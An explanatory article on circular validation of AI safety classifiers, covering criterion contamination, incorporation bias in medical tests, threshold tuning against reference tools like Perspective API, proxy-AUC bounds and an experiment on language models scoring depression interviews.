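# Circular validation of AI safety classifiers

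## Classifiers, reference tools and what validation is meant to show

A safety classifier is a program that scores text, or a record of what an AI model did, for harm and flags anything that scores above a set level. Companies run these classifiers on users' comments, requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. Validation means gathering evidence that a classifier does its job. It becomes circular when the standard used to check the classifier also helped to shape it.

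Suppose a team runs a comment filter for a forum. It has no labelled comments of its own, so it buys access to a vendor's toxicity scores, which are numbers between 0 and 1 like those from Google's Perspective API. The team runs both programs over 1,000 comments and counts a comment as toxic if the vendor scores it at 0.5 or more. It then adjusts its own filter's cut-off until the two sets of flagged comments match as closely as possible. At the best setting, the two programs agree on 960 comments, and the team reports that its filter is 96% accurate. But nobody read the comments to decide which were toxic, and the team chose the best cut-off using the same comments on which it reports the result.

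### What a classifier produces, and how people score it

Most classifiers give each item a numerical score and flag it if the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Training sets the weights, the numbers inside the program that turn a text into a score. Hyperparameters are settings the developer picks before training starts, such as how many times the program passes over its examples. If the classifier is a language model, the developer can also reword its prompt. Tuning means choosing any of these to improve a chosen measure.

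The usual measures all come from comparing the classifier's flags or scores with a list of right answers:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.
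- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is the easiest measure to understand but often the least useful. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, decline to use it for medical tests: if one patient in a thousand has a disease, a test that always comes back negative is 99.9% accurate. Likewise, a filter that never flags anything is highly accurate when the harms it is meant to catch are rare.

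Precision can mislead because it depends on the proportion of harmful items the tester put into the sample. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a rare spinal abscess that compared 63 patients who had it with 126 who did not. Five of the patients with the abscess and one of the others showed a classic triad of symptoms, which gives a precision of five in six, or 83%. That figure holds only where a third of the patients examined have an abscess, and the researchers set that proportion by choosing two comparison patients for each case. F1 is calculated partly from precision, so an F1 score from a test set that is half harmful is a poor guide to performance on a forum where one comment in a hundred is harmful.

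Unlike the other measures, AUC does not change when the threshold moves, because it depends only on how the scores rank the items. The forum team could have raised its agreement, F1 or sensitivity by moving the threshold, but to raise its AUC it would have had to change the scores, for instance by retraining.

### Construct, reference tool and criterion

All of these measures require a set of right answers, and the formulas work the same way whether a person or a tool supplies them. Three terms help distinguish these cases. The construct is the property one wants to measure, here toxicity. The reference tool is the instrument whose outputs someone treats as correct, here the vendor's score. The criterion is the measurement used to judge the classifier. The forum team used its reference tool as the criterion, but it could have used human readers' verdicts instead.

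A criterion is never identical to the construct it stands for. Psychologists have argued over this in personnel testing for a century. In 1949, R. L. Thorndike wrote of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) uses the phrase to stress that any measure one can collect only approximates that goal. In its account, the implications of a validation study depend first on whether the criterion is sound and only secondarily on the strength of the statistical relationship. For years, the American armed forces had checked their aptitude test against grades in military training, because the grades were credible, reasonably reliable and available. But the grades came mostly from written tests, which left out much of what the job required, such as handling equipment. A vendor's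 toxicity score attracts developers for similar reasons: it is available, inexpensive and consistent.

A figure like the forum team's 96% can therefore support either the claim that the filter reproduces the vendor's tool or the claim that it detects toxic comments. To see how much these claims can differ, suppose that careful readers go through the same 1,000 comments without seeing either program's scores. The numbers are invented. The filter flags 200 of the comments.

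| | Vendor's tool as criterion | Readers as criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Comments counted as toxic | 200 | 150 |
| Of these, flagged by the filter | 180 | 100 |
| Same answer overall | 96% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 67% |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 88% |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

Both columns use the same filter and threshold. The left-hand column is good evidence for the first claim, which may be enough if the team only wants a cheaper copy of the vendor's service. To infer the second claim from that column, the team must also assume that the vendor's tool detects toxicity in this forum's kind of comment well enough to stand in for the readers. The size of the gap for real classifiers has to be measured.

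Psychologists now include this distinction in their definition of validity. *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?*, a guide from 2026, states that only the conclusions people draw from a test's scores can be more or less valid, not the test itself. By this definition, the forum team's filter is neither valid nor invalid, but one interpretation of its score is well supported and nobody has yet checked the other.

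Kohn and colleagues make the same distinction in emergency medicine. Some studies of heart ultrasound take the treating doctor's final diagnosis as the truth, although the doctor knew the ultrasound result when making it. They write that such a study "actually answers a different question", namely how well the test predicts the diagnosis rather than the disease.

### How a reference tool gets into a classifier

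The forum team used the vendor's tool to choose its threshold. A team that rewords a language model's prompt until the model's verdicts match the tool's is doing the same thing. In both cases the developer keeps whatever setting agrees best with the tool, so agreement is expected. If the team also reports the result on the same items it used to choose the setting, it adds a separate fault, sample reuse, which inflates the figure even when the criterion is flawless.

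Training labels can pass a reference tool's errors to a classifier more directly. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so a developer may run the tool over a million comments and train a new classifier on its outputs. If the tool gives a higher score to any comment with a swear word, including friendly banter, the new classifier will tend to do the same. When the developer then tests the classifier against the tool, these shared errors (mistakes that both make on the same items) count as correct answers.

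The tool can also decide which items people see. Toxic comments are rare, and a random sample would waste most of the labellers' time, so a team may send them mainly the comments that the tool scored high. The labels are real human judgements, but toxic comments left out because the tool scored them low cannot count against a classifier that also misses them. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example from medicine, a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen was present in 96% of those who turned out to have appendicitis and in 95% of those who did not. The sign looked worthless because surgeons had relied on it when deciding whom to operate on, so children without it had mostly never entered the study. This kind of selection raises measured sensitivity and lowers measured specificity.

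Lastly, a team may show its labellers the tool's score, perhaps to save them time. Kohn and colleagues also describe a case of this, in which two cardiologists decided which patients in a study had acute heart failure. The cardiologists saw the chest X-rays but not the results of the blood test being studied. The researchers then reported in passing that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. For Kohn and colleagues, that finding shows only how much weight the two cardiologists gave to heart size. The same labels were a fair standard for the blood test but not for the X-ray, so whether a criterion is independent depends on which instrument it is used to test.

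Using the tool to select test examples and showing its scores to labellers are harder to spot than the other two, because in both cases the test set's makers can truthfully say that humans labelled it.

### Criterion contamination

Psychologists recognized this fault before it had a settled name. In the section of their manual headed *Criteria of Vocational Success*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) advise that anyone who rates workers for a validation study should do so without knowledge of the tests, because the rater is otherwise likely to have success in the tests in mind instead of success in the job. The term "criterion contamination" is usually traced to R. M. Bellows, who wrote on vocational criteria in 1941. In *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that psychologists insisted on validation but put little effort into constructing criteria,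 and named Bellows among the few exceptions. G. B. Brumback returned to criterion contamination in 1969.

The term has a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, which the National Research Council uses, a criterion is contaminated when anything irrelevant to the construct affects it, as when training grades depend on verbal ability more than the job does. In the narrow sense, the information behind the prediction overlaps with the information behind the criterion. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American society for industrial and organizational psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions on the job. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the decisions. The narrow sense is the important one for safety classifiers because, according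 to the National Research Council, contamination does most damage when the irrelevant factor in the criterion is correlated with the predictor. A habit that a classifier has picked up from a vendor makes the classifier look better than it is when the vendor's scores are the criterion, while random errors in those scores would make it look worse.

Tuning goes further than the supervisor does, because the developer changes the test to fit the criterion. Gulliksen (1976), in *When High Validity May Indicate a Faulty Criterion*, observed that test developers usually accept whatever criterion is available as final and revise their tests until they agree with it. Some tests had high validity figures even though their content gave little reason to expect good predictions, while some that should have predicted well had low figures. Changing the criterion often reversed the order. Gulliksen recommended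 evaluating the criterion as part of developing any aptitude test, especially when a validity figure looked too high or too low for the test's content. A developer who sees a crude filter match a toxicity score almost perfectly has the same reason to examine the score.

### Incorporation bias

In medicine the equivalent fault is incorporation bias, in which the result of the test under study forms part of the standard used to decide who has the disease. Kohn and colleagues state that this raises both sensitivity and specificity above what an independent standard would give. The bias is most worrying when a study finds that a test is excellent. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study with the opposite result. It evaluated scans for blocked brain shunts in children, and the standard was a neurosurgeon's decision to operate. The surgeons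 had certainly looked at the scans, but the scans performed poorly even with that advantage, so removing the bias could only have made the results worse.

The most familiar example is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors measure it to check whether a patient with chest pain has had a heart attack. Under the current international definition, a heart attack requires a rise or fall in troponin with at least one value above the 99th percentile, along with clinical evidence that the heart muscle was short of blood. A study that uses this definition to measure how well troponin detects heart attacks is therefore partly testing troponin against itself.

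The obvious fix is to keep the people who make the diagnosis from seeing the test result. In *Clinical performance of the next generation Elecsys Troponin T high-sensitivity Gen 6*, a study of a new troponin assay, two clinicians review each case separately, a third settles any disagreement, and none of them sees the new assay's result. This keeps the result from influencing the diagnosis, but troponin is still part of the definition of a heart attack. First10EM's *Incorporation bias*, a page on an emergency physician's blog, points out that the validation is still circular when researchers use one troponin assay to judge another. *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women* (2017) states that no independent gold standard exists for the common kind of heart attack, in which a plaque ruptures and a clot forms, and that the choice of reference test strongly influences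 the results.

*Comparison of Troponin in a Prehospital Blood Sample and Risk Scores* (Delgado Benito, Ramos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a Spanish study, gives some idea of how to weigh a figure obtained under these conditions. The researchers took blood from 333 patients with chest pain when the ambulance doctor first reached them, and analysed it only later, so the hospital cardiologists could not have known the result. Over the next 30 days, 82 patients died, had a heart attack or needed an unplanned procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The ambulance troponin separated these patients from the others with an AUC of 0.916. However, 53 of the 82 had heart attacks, which the cardiologists diagnosed using the standard definition, which includes troponin. Some of the 0.916 is therefore probably circular, but probably not all of it. The first troponin test in hospital, which was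 part of the patients' ordinary care, reached only 0.821, even though overlap with the diagnosis should have favoured that test.

In the same study, Delgado Benito and colleagues also did much the same with a threshold as the forum team, but more carefully. They chose the highest cut-off that would miss no patient in their cohort, 80 nanograms per litre, which guaranteed the 100% sensitivity they reported for that cohort. They acknowledge this and call the threshold exploratory until someone tests it on other patients.

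A test and the reference it is checked against can overlap even when they are different tests. *Rethinking neuropsychological test validity in dementia assessment* (2025), which reviews how researchers validate dementia tests, notes that a diagnosis can be made without the results of the test under study and still rest on similar cognitive tests, so the two share elements from the start. A developer who tunes a filter to one vendor's toxicity score and then checks it against a second vendor's has much the same problem if both vendors trained their models on similar comments with similar labelling instructions.

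## How tuning to a reference raises agreement but not accuracy

The forum team's 96% could be too high because the team reused its sample, which can raise the figure by luck, and because the filter may share mistakes with the vendor's tool. Testing on new comments fixes the first problem. But if the vendor's tool labels those comments too, shared mistakes will still count as correct, however many comments the team collects.

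### Luck in the choice of a setting

Suppose 50 filters each decide by tossing a coin, and someone scores them all on the same 100 comments. Every filter has a true accuracy of 50%, but the scores will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the best score will average about 61%. With 1,000 filters, the best would average about 66%. On new comments, the top-scoring filter would average 50%. Using more comments shrinks the effect, and with 1,000 comments the best of 50 filters would average under 54%.

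Luck usually has less effect with real settings, because cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.51 flag nearly the same comments and so get nearly the same ones right by chance. It has more effect when the harm is rare, because the team estimates sensitivity from the toxic comments alone. If only 100 of the 1,000 test comments are toxic and the true sensitivity is 85%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points.

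The mental-test theorist Edward Cureton raised the problem in 1950 in a short paper called "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney". According to a summary by the psychologist Hal Pashler, relayed in Gelman (2009), *A longstanding principle in statistics*, Cureton asked what a validity figure is worth if the developer calculates it from the same data used to choose the test's questions. Pashler thought the suspiciously high correlations that brain-imaging researchers were reporting had the same problem, with voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) in place of test questions.

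The remedy, testing on data that was not used for fitting, dates from the same years. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) traces it to a symposium at the Psychometric Society's 1950 meeting, where Cureton was one of four speakers. A developer fits the weights of a test on one sample of people and then measures the correlation with the criterion in a second sample. Cureton explained that this is necessary because the best-fitting weights fit everything in the first sample, including its sampling errors. Mosier, another of the speakers, addressed the waste of setting half the data aside by fitting on each half in turn and testing on the other. In machine learning, *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a list on a research blog, calls choosing settings by their performance on the test set "parameter tweak overfitting", and its first remedy is to hold back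 untouched examples for testing.

In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated medical studies to measure how much tuning a threshold inflates apparent accuracy. Each study used the cut-off with the highest Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) in its own data. In a small study, lowering the cut-off can catch one more sick patient without misclassifying any more healthy ones, just because no healthy patient happened to score in the gap. Choosing the highest index favours the cut-offs where such accidents help most. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies of 40 patients and 86% in studies of 200. Methods that smooth the data or assume a shape for the distribution of scores reduced the bias, but did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

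The chosen cut-off also varies from sample to sample. A simulation reported in *data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimate* (2021) drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes from 13,255 records of a questionnaire that screens for depression after childbirth. The "optimal" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 points in samples of 100, and from 6 to 16 in samples of 200. A developer who tunes on 100 messages may therefore choose a very different threshold than they would have chosen with another 100.

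Good evidence suggests that luck matters less on the large test sets common in machine learning. The researcher Benjamin Recht built a new version of a widely used benchmark by the original procedure and ran years of published models on it. *train test split* (2025) recounts that scores were lower on the new set, but the models kept their order. If years of picking winners on one test set had mostly rewarded luck, the order should have changed. The lower scores also show that performance can fall on new data even when developers gather the data in the same way. For a safety classifier with thousands of test items and a few dozen settings, tuning and scoring on the same items probably inflates the score by a point or so, and holding some items back removes the inflation.

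### Errors that new items do not remove

Call the true label of a message T, the reference tool's label R and the classifier's label C. Then P(R≠T) is the tool's error rate, P(C≠T) is the classifier's, and P(C≠R) is how often the two disagree. Whenever the classifier is wrong, either it disagrees with the tool or it agrees with a tool that is also wrong. So

P(C≠T) ≤ P(C≠R) + P(R≠T).

The same argument works with the letters exchanged. The tool's error rate cannot exceed P(C≠R) + P(C≠T), and the rate of disagreement cannot exceed P(C≠T) + P(R≠T). Rearranging these two gives a lower limit:

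P(C≠T) ≥ |P(C≠R) − P(R≠T)|.

When the classifier agrees perfectly with the tool, P(C≠R) is zero, both limits equal P(R≠T), and the classifier's error rate equals the tool's. Any two of the three rates also put limits on the third. In the invented forum table, the filter disagreed with the vendor's tool on 4% of comments and with the careful readers on 15%, so the tool must have disagreed with the readers on between 11% and 19%.

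When there are only two possible labels, each disagreement between the classifier and the reference tool either corrects one of the tool's mistakes or adds a new one. The classifier's error rate is therefore the tool's error rate, plus the rate of new mistakes, minus the rate of corrections. The classifier can be more accurate than the tool only if it disagrees with the tool and more than half of the disagreements are corrections. Tuning the classifier to maximize agreement removes these corrections along with the new mistakes.

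In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 100 are harmful. The reference tool flags 80 of the harmful messages and 90 of the harmless ones. A developer compares two settings of a new classifier, A and B, and has tuned B to agree with the tool.

| | Reference tool | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged (of 100) | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| Harmless messages flagged (of 900) | 90 | 50 | 90 |
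| Accuracy | 89% | 93.5% | 89% |
| Precision | 47% | 63% | 47% |
| Agreement with the tool | – | 84.1% | 97.6% |
| Tool's mistakes corrected | – | 102 | 12 |
| New mistakes | – | 57 | 12 |
| Mistakes shared with the tool | – | 8 | 98 |

Among messages with the same true label, setting A's errors are independent of the tool's. Setting A flags 85% of the harmful messages that the tool catches and 85% of those that the tool misses, so both flag 68 harmful messages and both miss 3. Among the harmless messages, both flag 5 and both pass 765, which brings the total number of agreements to 841. Setting B and the tool both flag 78 harmful messages and 80 harmless ones, and they disagree on only 24 messages in total.

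A developer who looks only at agreement will choose setting B and report a gain of 13.5 points. But B misses 5 more harmful messages than A and flags 40 more harmless ones, so its accuracy is 4.5 points lower.

A fresh test set labeled by the same tool would not reveal this. On another 1,000 messages of the same kind, B's agreement would again be within about a point of 97.6%, and A would again look much worse. With a million new messages, the developer would know B's agreement to within a few hundredths of a point but nothing more about its accuracy.

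All of this depends on the tool's mistakes following a pattern that the classifier can learn from the text, as when a tool scores friendly swearing as toxic. If the tool instead mislabels 11% of messages at random, whatever they contain, no classifier can predict those errors on new messages. A classifier with error rate x then has an expected agreement with the tool of 89% − 0.78x, so the setting with the highest agreement on new messages is also the most accurate, and it may well be more accurate than the tool that trained it. Tuning to such a tool therefore does little harm, given enough labels.

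Agreement that exceeds the tool's own accuracy is one sign that the errors are systematic. The classifier and the tool cannot both be right more often than the tool is right, so any agreement beyond that must consist of shared mistakes. Here the tool is right on 890 messages and B agrees with it on 976, so they must share at least 86 mistakes, and they actually share 98. To run this check, or to correct an agreement figure statistically for the tool's errors, the developer must first know how accurate the tool is on messages like these. The developer can't measure that from the tool's own labels, but can use human labels if the labellers did not start from a language model's suggestions.

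### What the threshold can and cannot change

The developer could not have turned A into B by moving the threshold. A flags 135 messages and B flags 170, so the developer would have had to lower the threshold, which only adds messages to those already flagged. B would then catch every harmful message that A catches, but it catches five fewer. The developer must have changed the classifier's scores, by retraining it or rewording its prompt.

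Tuning a classifier's threshold to match a reference tool does harm by changing how many messages the classifier flags. Two programs that flag different shares of the messages must disagree on at least the difference. The tool flags 17% of messages, but only 10% are harmful. A classifier that flags 10% can therefore agree with the tool on at most 93% of messages, and it would have to flag at least 14.6% to reach 97.6% agreement. If it flags 17%, as the tool does, it flags 170 of the 1,000 messages in the sample, and at least 70 of those are harmless because the sample has only 100 harmful messages.

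Tuning the threshold to agree with a reference can lower accuracy even when the classifier ranks messages perfectly. Suppose a classifier ranks all 100 harmful messages above all 900 harmless ones, so its AUC against the truth is 1 wherever the threshold is set. With the threshold set to flag exactly 100 messages, it makes no mistakes and agrees with the tool on 89% of messages. Suppose the next 70 messages in its ranking are harmless ones that the tool flags, perhaps because both programs react to swear words. If the developer lowers the threshold to flag them too, agreement rises to 96% and accuracy falls to 93%.

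How far the flag rate drifts towards the tool's depends on which messages score just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold improves agreement as long as the tool flags more than half of the newly flagged messages, and improves accuracy as long as more than half of them are harmful. For a classifier whose scores resemble the tool's, the thresholds at which agreement and accuracy stop improving can be far apart. For setting A, the flag rate may not drift at all, because nearly all the messages it leaves unflagged are harmless and the tool flags only one in ten of those.

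### A perfect AUC against the wrong labels

Although AUC does not depend on the threshold, a high AUC against a reference tool's labels does not by itself show that a classifier is accurate. Xiao (2026) proves in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* that a classifier can have an AUC of 1 against those labels and any AUC from 0 to 1 against the truth.

Xiao starts from a formal definition of criterion contamination. In the letters used above, there is a population of items, each with a true label T and a proxy label R. There is also a surface statistic, a single number calculated from each item, such as how much its wording overlaps with a stored text. The classifier's score depends on the item only through this number and never goes down when the number goes up. An evaluation is contaminated if it meets these conditions:

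- The evaluator uses R as the right answer.
- The surface statistic correlates positively with R.
- R differs from T on more than a zero share of items.

This requirement is weak. Even a panel of careful readers who never saw any program's output would meet it if longer or ruder messages were more often harmful and the panel made one mistake. The definition is therefore much broader than the narrow sense of the term, in which the prediction and the criterion draw on the same information. Xiao says explicitly that meeting the requirement does not show that the coupling raised the AUC, or even that the AUC against the proxy is the higher of the two.

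The proof uses an example in which every item has two independent random numbers, S and U, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The classifier's score is S, and the reference tool labels an item harmful if S is above ½. Every item the tool labels harmful therefore scores higher than every item it labels harmless, so the AUC against the tool is 1.

Let *a* be any number with 0 ≤ *a* < 1. Let the true label match the tool's label when U is at most *a*, and be the opposite otherwise. Half of the items are truly harmful. Of these, a fraction *a* have scores in the upper half of the range and 1 − *a* in the lower half. For the truly harmless items, the fractions are reversed.

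To find the AUC against the truth, draw one harmful and one harmless item at random. With probability a² the harmful item is in the upper half and the harmless one in the lower half, and the harmful item scores higher. With probability 2a(1 − a) both are in the same half, and the harmful item scores higher half the time. In the remaining cases it scores lower. The AUC is therefore

a² + a(1 − a) = a.

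For example, a = 0.7 gives 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.7. Xiao uses a different ground truth, in which an item is harmful only if S is above ¾, to reach an AUC of exactly 1 while the labels still differ. The tool is then wrong about a quarter of all items, but the ranking remains perfect.

In the main construction, a is also the share of items that the tool labels correctly. An AUC of 0 requires a tool that labels every item incorrectly, and no developer would choose such a tool as a reference. The proof shows that a developer cannot infer anything about the truth from the proxy AUC alone, but they can infer more if they have some knowledge of how the tool's labels relate to the truth.

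Xiao gives one condition under which performance does carry over. It limits the total variation distance between the scores of the truly harmful items and the scores of the items that the tool calls harmful. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two score distributions assign to the same set of scores, and it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance is at most ε₊ for harmful items and at most ε₋ for harmless items, the AUC against the tool's labels (the proxy AUC) differs from the AUC against the truth by at most ε₊ + ε₋. This is because AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, and replacing either group changes that chance by no more than the distance between the old group's scores and the new group's. For example, if ε₊ is 0.05 and ε₋ is 0.02, a proxy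 AUC of 0.97 means that the AUC against the truth is at least 0.90.

The guarantee is hard to obtain when harms are rare. In the 1,000-message example, the tool is 89% accurate, but 90 of the 170 messages it flags are harmless. From the counts alone, we can conclude only that ε₊ is at most 0.53 and ε₋ at most 0.10. A classifier with an AUC of 0.99 against the tool's labels is then guaranteed an AUC of only 0.36 against the truth, which is worse than random guessing. The classifier may still do well, because the true distances may be far smaller and the condition is sufficient but not necessary. To find out, the developer needs true labels for a sample of messages, and with those it is simpler to calculate the AUC against the truth directly.

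Xiao also proposes summarizing the gap as 1 minus the ratio of the true AUC to the proxy AUC. If the true AUC is 0.7 and the proxy AUC is 1, the result is 0.3. This summary makes sense only if both AUCs come from the same items. If a developer measures agreement with a tool on one set of messages and accuracy against human readers on another, the result also reflects any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

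### An experiment with the same people and two interviews

The effect of contamination in real studies is hard to judge for the same reason. In some studies, a language model or other algorithm read people's answers to the questions on a depression questionnaire and predicted their scores on that questionnaire, with correlations of about .7. One study that predicted depression scores from Facebook posts found a correlation of .37. But the studies used different people, questionnaires and models, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from overlap between the text and the score.

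Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, held the people, the criterion and the models constant and changed only the text the models read. They recruited 110 people at a university, most of them students, and interviewed each person twice in one sitting. The first interview covered education and work, relationships, sleep and exercise, health, and hopes for the future. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. The criterion was the number of symptoms recorded in the second interview. Three language models then judged whether each symptom was present, reading the transcript of one interview at a time.

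GPT-4 Turbo's totals correlated .90 with the criterion when it read the symptom interview and .57 when it read the life-history interview. The correlation fell from .90 to .56 for GPT-4o and from .88 to .63 for Llama 3 70B. Scoring the symptom interview was close to transcription, since the participants had just answered the ten questions that determined the score. Li and colleagues argue that the .90 measures reliability, meaning how well a second scorer reproduces the first scorer's reading of one interview. In the forum team's case, a figure like this supports the claim that the filter copies the vendor's tool.

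Contamination accounts for only part of the drop from .90 to .57, because the life-history interview also contained less information about symptoms. One participant described eating healthily and not being picky, so the model reasonably recorded no change in appetite. The same person then reported a change in the symptom interview, and the model's answer counted as an error. Some overlap also remained, because the life-history interviewers asked directly about sleep and appetite. When the researchers removed each symptom from the totals in turn, leaving out sleep or appetite changed the correlation by at most about .04.

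The participants had also filled in a separate depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, so the researchers had a criterion that came from neither interview. GPT-4 Turbo's totals from the symptom interview correlated .53 with the questionnaire, and its totals from the life history correlated .55. If the symptom interview had let the model measure depression much better, the first correlation should have been higher than the second.

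| Model | Text read | Correlation with interview score | Correlation with questionnaire | Rank correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Symptom interview | .90 | .53 | .61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Life history | .57 | .55 | .55 |
| GPT-4o | Symptom interview | .90 | .54 | .62 |
| GPT-4o | Life history | .56 | .49 | .53 |
| Llama 3 70B | Symptom interview | .88 | .50 | .58 |
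| Llama 3 70B | Life history | .63 | .51 | .47 |

The symptom interview keeps an advantage of .06 to .11 against the independent measure for all three models in the rank correlations, which compare only the order of the participants. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage disappears is therefore slightly too strong. With 110 people, each of these correlations has a standard error of about .07, so the remaining advantage could be real or due to chance. It is far smaller than the gap of .33 that GPT-4 Turbo showed on the contaminated criterion.

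The interviewers' own score correlated only .58 with the questionnaire, which also limits how well any copy of that score could do. If a model correlates .90 with that score and its departures from it are unrelated to the questionnaire, its expected correlation with the questionnaire is about .90 × .58 = .52, very close to the .53 that GPT-4 Turbo reached. So an accurate copy of an imperfect criterion should show this fall from .90 to .53, just as setting B ended up with the accuracy of its reference tool. The .55 from the life history is more surprising, because it nearly matches the interviewers' .58 although the model never read the symptom questions.

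The experiment is limited as evidence about safety classifiers, and its gap of .33 does not estimate how much tuning inflates a classifier's figures. The researchers used ready-made models with one fixed prompting method and tuned nothing. The contamination came from the text the models read, whereas tuning introduces it through a classifier's threshold, prompt or weights. A safety classifier also has no equivalent of the life-history interview, because both the classifier and any human labeller have to read the message whose harm is in question. Reading the same message does not contaminate the labeller's verdict.

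The experiment's design applies to safety classifiers better than its numbers do. Because the same people supplied every score, the experiment could show that a very high figure on a coupled criterion can come with almost no advantage on a separate one. A comparable test of a safety classifier would run two copies of the classifier on the same messages, with only one copy tuned to the reference tool, and compare both with the judgments of readers who had seen neither program's output.

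## The case for relying on agreement with an established tool

A test like that needs human readers, and many researchers use an established tool instead. Some do it to save money. Others argue that a shared tool is the better standard for their purpose, or the only one available.

### A shared tool with known faults

Google's Jigsaw unit has offered Perspective API free since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 use it to evaluate language models and 50 use it to measure toxicity in online discussion. Because so many groups used the same tool, researchers could compare new results with older ones, and each new study gave the next researcher more reason to choose it.

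HELM, a benchmark that runs many language models through the same tasks, also uses Perspective. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) explains that newer detectors led the hate-speech leaderboards, but that HELM's developers preferred an extensively tested tool with well-understood limits to "potentially better but largely unproven" ones. They also released all the text the models generated, so that anyone could rescore it with another detector and see whether the conclusions changed.

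The argument has force because researchers can allow for a tool's faults only if someone has looked for them. For example, a researcher who knows that Perspective overrates the toxicity of African-American English can distrust its high scores on that dialect. Hartmann and colleagues criticize Perspective severely but concede that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. The volume of criticism therefore does not show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors.

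Knowing a tool's faults reduces the damage they do only if someone acts on that knowledge. HELM's developers used Perspective to score models that other people had built, but a developer who tunes a classifier to match Perspective builds its known faults into a new product.

Comparability also depends on using the tool in the same way. HELM generated 5 continuations of each prompt, while RealToxicityPrompts, an earlier benchmark, used 25. HELM also took Perspective's score for the first section of a text instead of its score for the whole text. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) concludes that the two benchmarks' results are not comparable. Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective without notice, which undermines comparisons over time. It will close the tool at the end of 2026.

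Researchers sometimes support a tool by showing that it agrees with other tools. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of toxic posts on Twitter, reports that Perspective's scores correlate 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's Moderation API. Detoxify was trained on data from public competitions run by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so the higher correlation partly reflects this shared origin. The correlation with OpenAI's tool is probably better evidence, although it and Perspective could both be reacting to the same swear words.

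### The cost of human labels

Human labeling is slow and can harm the people who do it. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe the cognitive and emotional overload of content reviewers and the difficulty of getting thousands of them to apply the same rule consistently. They list less exposure to graphic material as one benefit of automation.

For some uses, no labels exist. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models. The main collection of Norwegian tests has 24 datasets but no safety component, and the agency may not be able to afford to build one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that developers use classifiers that read a written policy when they have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk.

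There is also some statistical support for cheap labels. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recommends collecting only one noisy label per item when benchmarking with unreliable annotators, which leaves money to label more items. But this helps only when the errors are random, and a tool's errors often follow a pattern.

The cost of human labels is a better reason to train on a tool's labels than to validate against them, because validation needs far fewer labels. If a classifier's true accuracy is 85%, a random sample of 400 human-labelled messages will estimate it with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Measuring sensitivity to rare harms costs more, because if 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 400 will include only about four of them. A team that cannot afford enough human labels may have to validate against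 a tool, but the tool's labels may still be wrong.

### Copying a larger classifier

Suppose a company has tested a large classifier against human judgements on its own traffic and now wants a cheaper replacement. It can use knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Since the student is meant to reproduce the teacher's outputs, agreement between the two measures how well it does so.

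Accuracy would be the wrong test of whether a student classifier reproduces its teacher's decisions. Two classifiers that each judge 90% of messages correctly can disagree on as many as 20%, so an equally accurate student could reverse a fifth of the teacher's decisions. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) also states that high accuracy in a student does not guarantee high agreement with its teacher.

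*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes fidelity (how closely the student matches the teacher) from generalization (how well the student performs on new items). When a large teacher generalizes much better than its student, raising fidelity is the most obvious way to close the gap. By the error limits given earlier, if the teacher is wrong on 5% of messages and the student disagrees with it on 2%, the student is wrong on at most 7%.

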